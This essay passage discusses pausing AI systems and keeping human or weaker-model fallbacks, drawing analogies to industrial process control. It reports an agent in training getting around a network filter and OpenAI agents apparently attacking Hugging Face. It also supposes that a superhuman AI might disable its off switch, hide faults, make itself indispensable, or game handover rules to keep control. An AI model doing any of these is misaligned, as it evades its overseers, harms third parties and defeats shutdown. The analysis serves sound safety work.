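OpenAI stopped some of its AI work in 2026, and nobody had to continue that work by hand. Axios (August 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and their use with tools.

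A paused training run is a set of stored files, so it doesn't drift towards a limit, and nobody has to carry out the next training step in the model's place. The company loses time and money, but it can take as long as it needs to decide what to do. Anthropic writes that a single company could pause immediately, although it thinks this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause.

However, stopping a system can't undo what it has already done. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An off switch would have worked at any point during the attack, but nobody knew they needed to use it.

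A pause also becomes harder once other work depends on the model. If a company's engineers can no longer manage without its best model, a pause would force them to slow down or use a weaker one. OpenAI's September pause covered only its most capable models, so the company presumably still had others to work with.

### Other ways to keep a fallback

A less capable AI could take over from a superhuman one, much as APC takes over from a learned optimizer. It could start at once, and people might understand it better. But it may be unable to hold the state it receives, and it would need to know what the first system was doing. *AgentBaton* (2026) describes tests in which one model stopped 30% or 75% of the way through a task and another continued. The best way to hand over the work depended on the models and on which was stronger. Handovers from one strong model to a weaker one followed a different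 pattern, and the researchers suspect this is partly because the strong model doesn't reveal its full reasoning.

Two AI systems may also share a flaw. If each fails on one day in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in 10,000 days. If one in ten of the first system's failures comes from a flaw that the second shares, both fail on the same day about once in 900 days. Models with similar training data may share many flaws, so a fallback should differ as much as possible from the system it replaces. An older model from the same company may be a poor choice if the problem is a harmful goal that both learned in training.

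Companies could also require a system to keep its work in states that people can manage. The hospital could cap bookings at 90, and a software team could insist on code that its engineers can change without AI. The chess and Bun cases suggest that this is feasible. But it reduces output, and a company that competes with less careful ones will be tempted to relax the rule. A written rule is also hard to enforce unless people regularly do the work themselves. The hospital could have its planners run the schedule for one day a month and lower the cap if they struggle.

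Many tasks can stop, as training did at OpenAI, and may not need human fallback. But people can come to depend on a service that was once optional. If a town closes its telephone helpline because an AI system answers every question, switching that system off a year later leaves residents with nobody to call. Organizations should periodically check whether a task can still stop.

### Where the analogy breaks down

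Engineers can estimate recoverable sets for a distillation column because they have equations for its physics and can measure how close it is to flooding. Nobody has such equations for a large codebase, a hospital or a financial market, and there may be no instrument that shows when people could no longer take over. For these systems, practice runs may be the only useful evidence, but they can't cover every state.

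The analogy can also make AI look harder to replace than it is. Text, designs and most code don't go out of control when the system that made them stops. People can often take weeks to work through them, with help from colleagues, while the crew of an unstable reactor has only minutes to act.

A more serious difference is that a plant's optimizer calculates valve positions and can't stop an operator from switching it off. A superhuman AI might disable the switch, hide a fault or make itself so necessary that nobody dares to remove it. It wouldn't need anything like a wish to survive to do this. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that if handovers happen only at the ends of sentences or paragraphs, a model could learn to avoid writing the marks that end them. It would then keep control because it scores better that way. The four-step argument assumed that the off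 switch works, so even a plant with a perfect record of operator takeovers would provide little reassurance about a system that can interfere with the switch.
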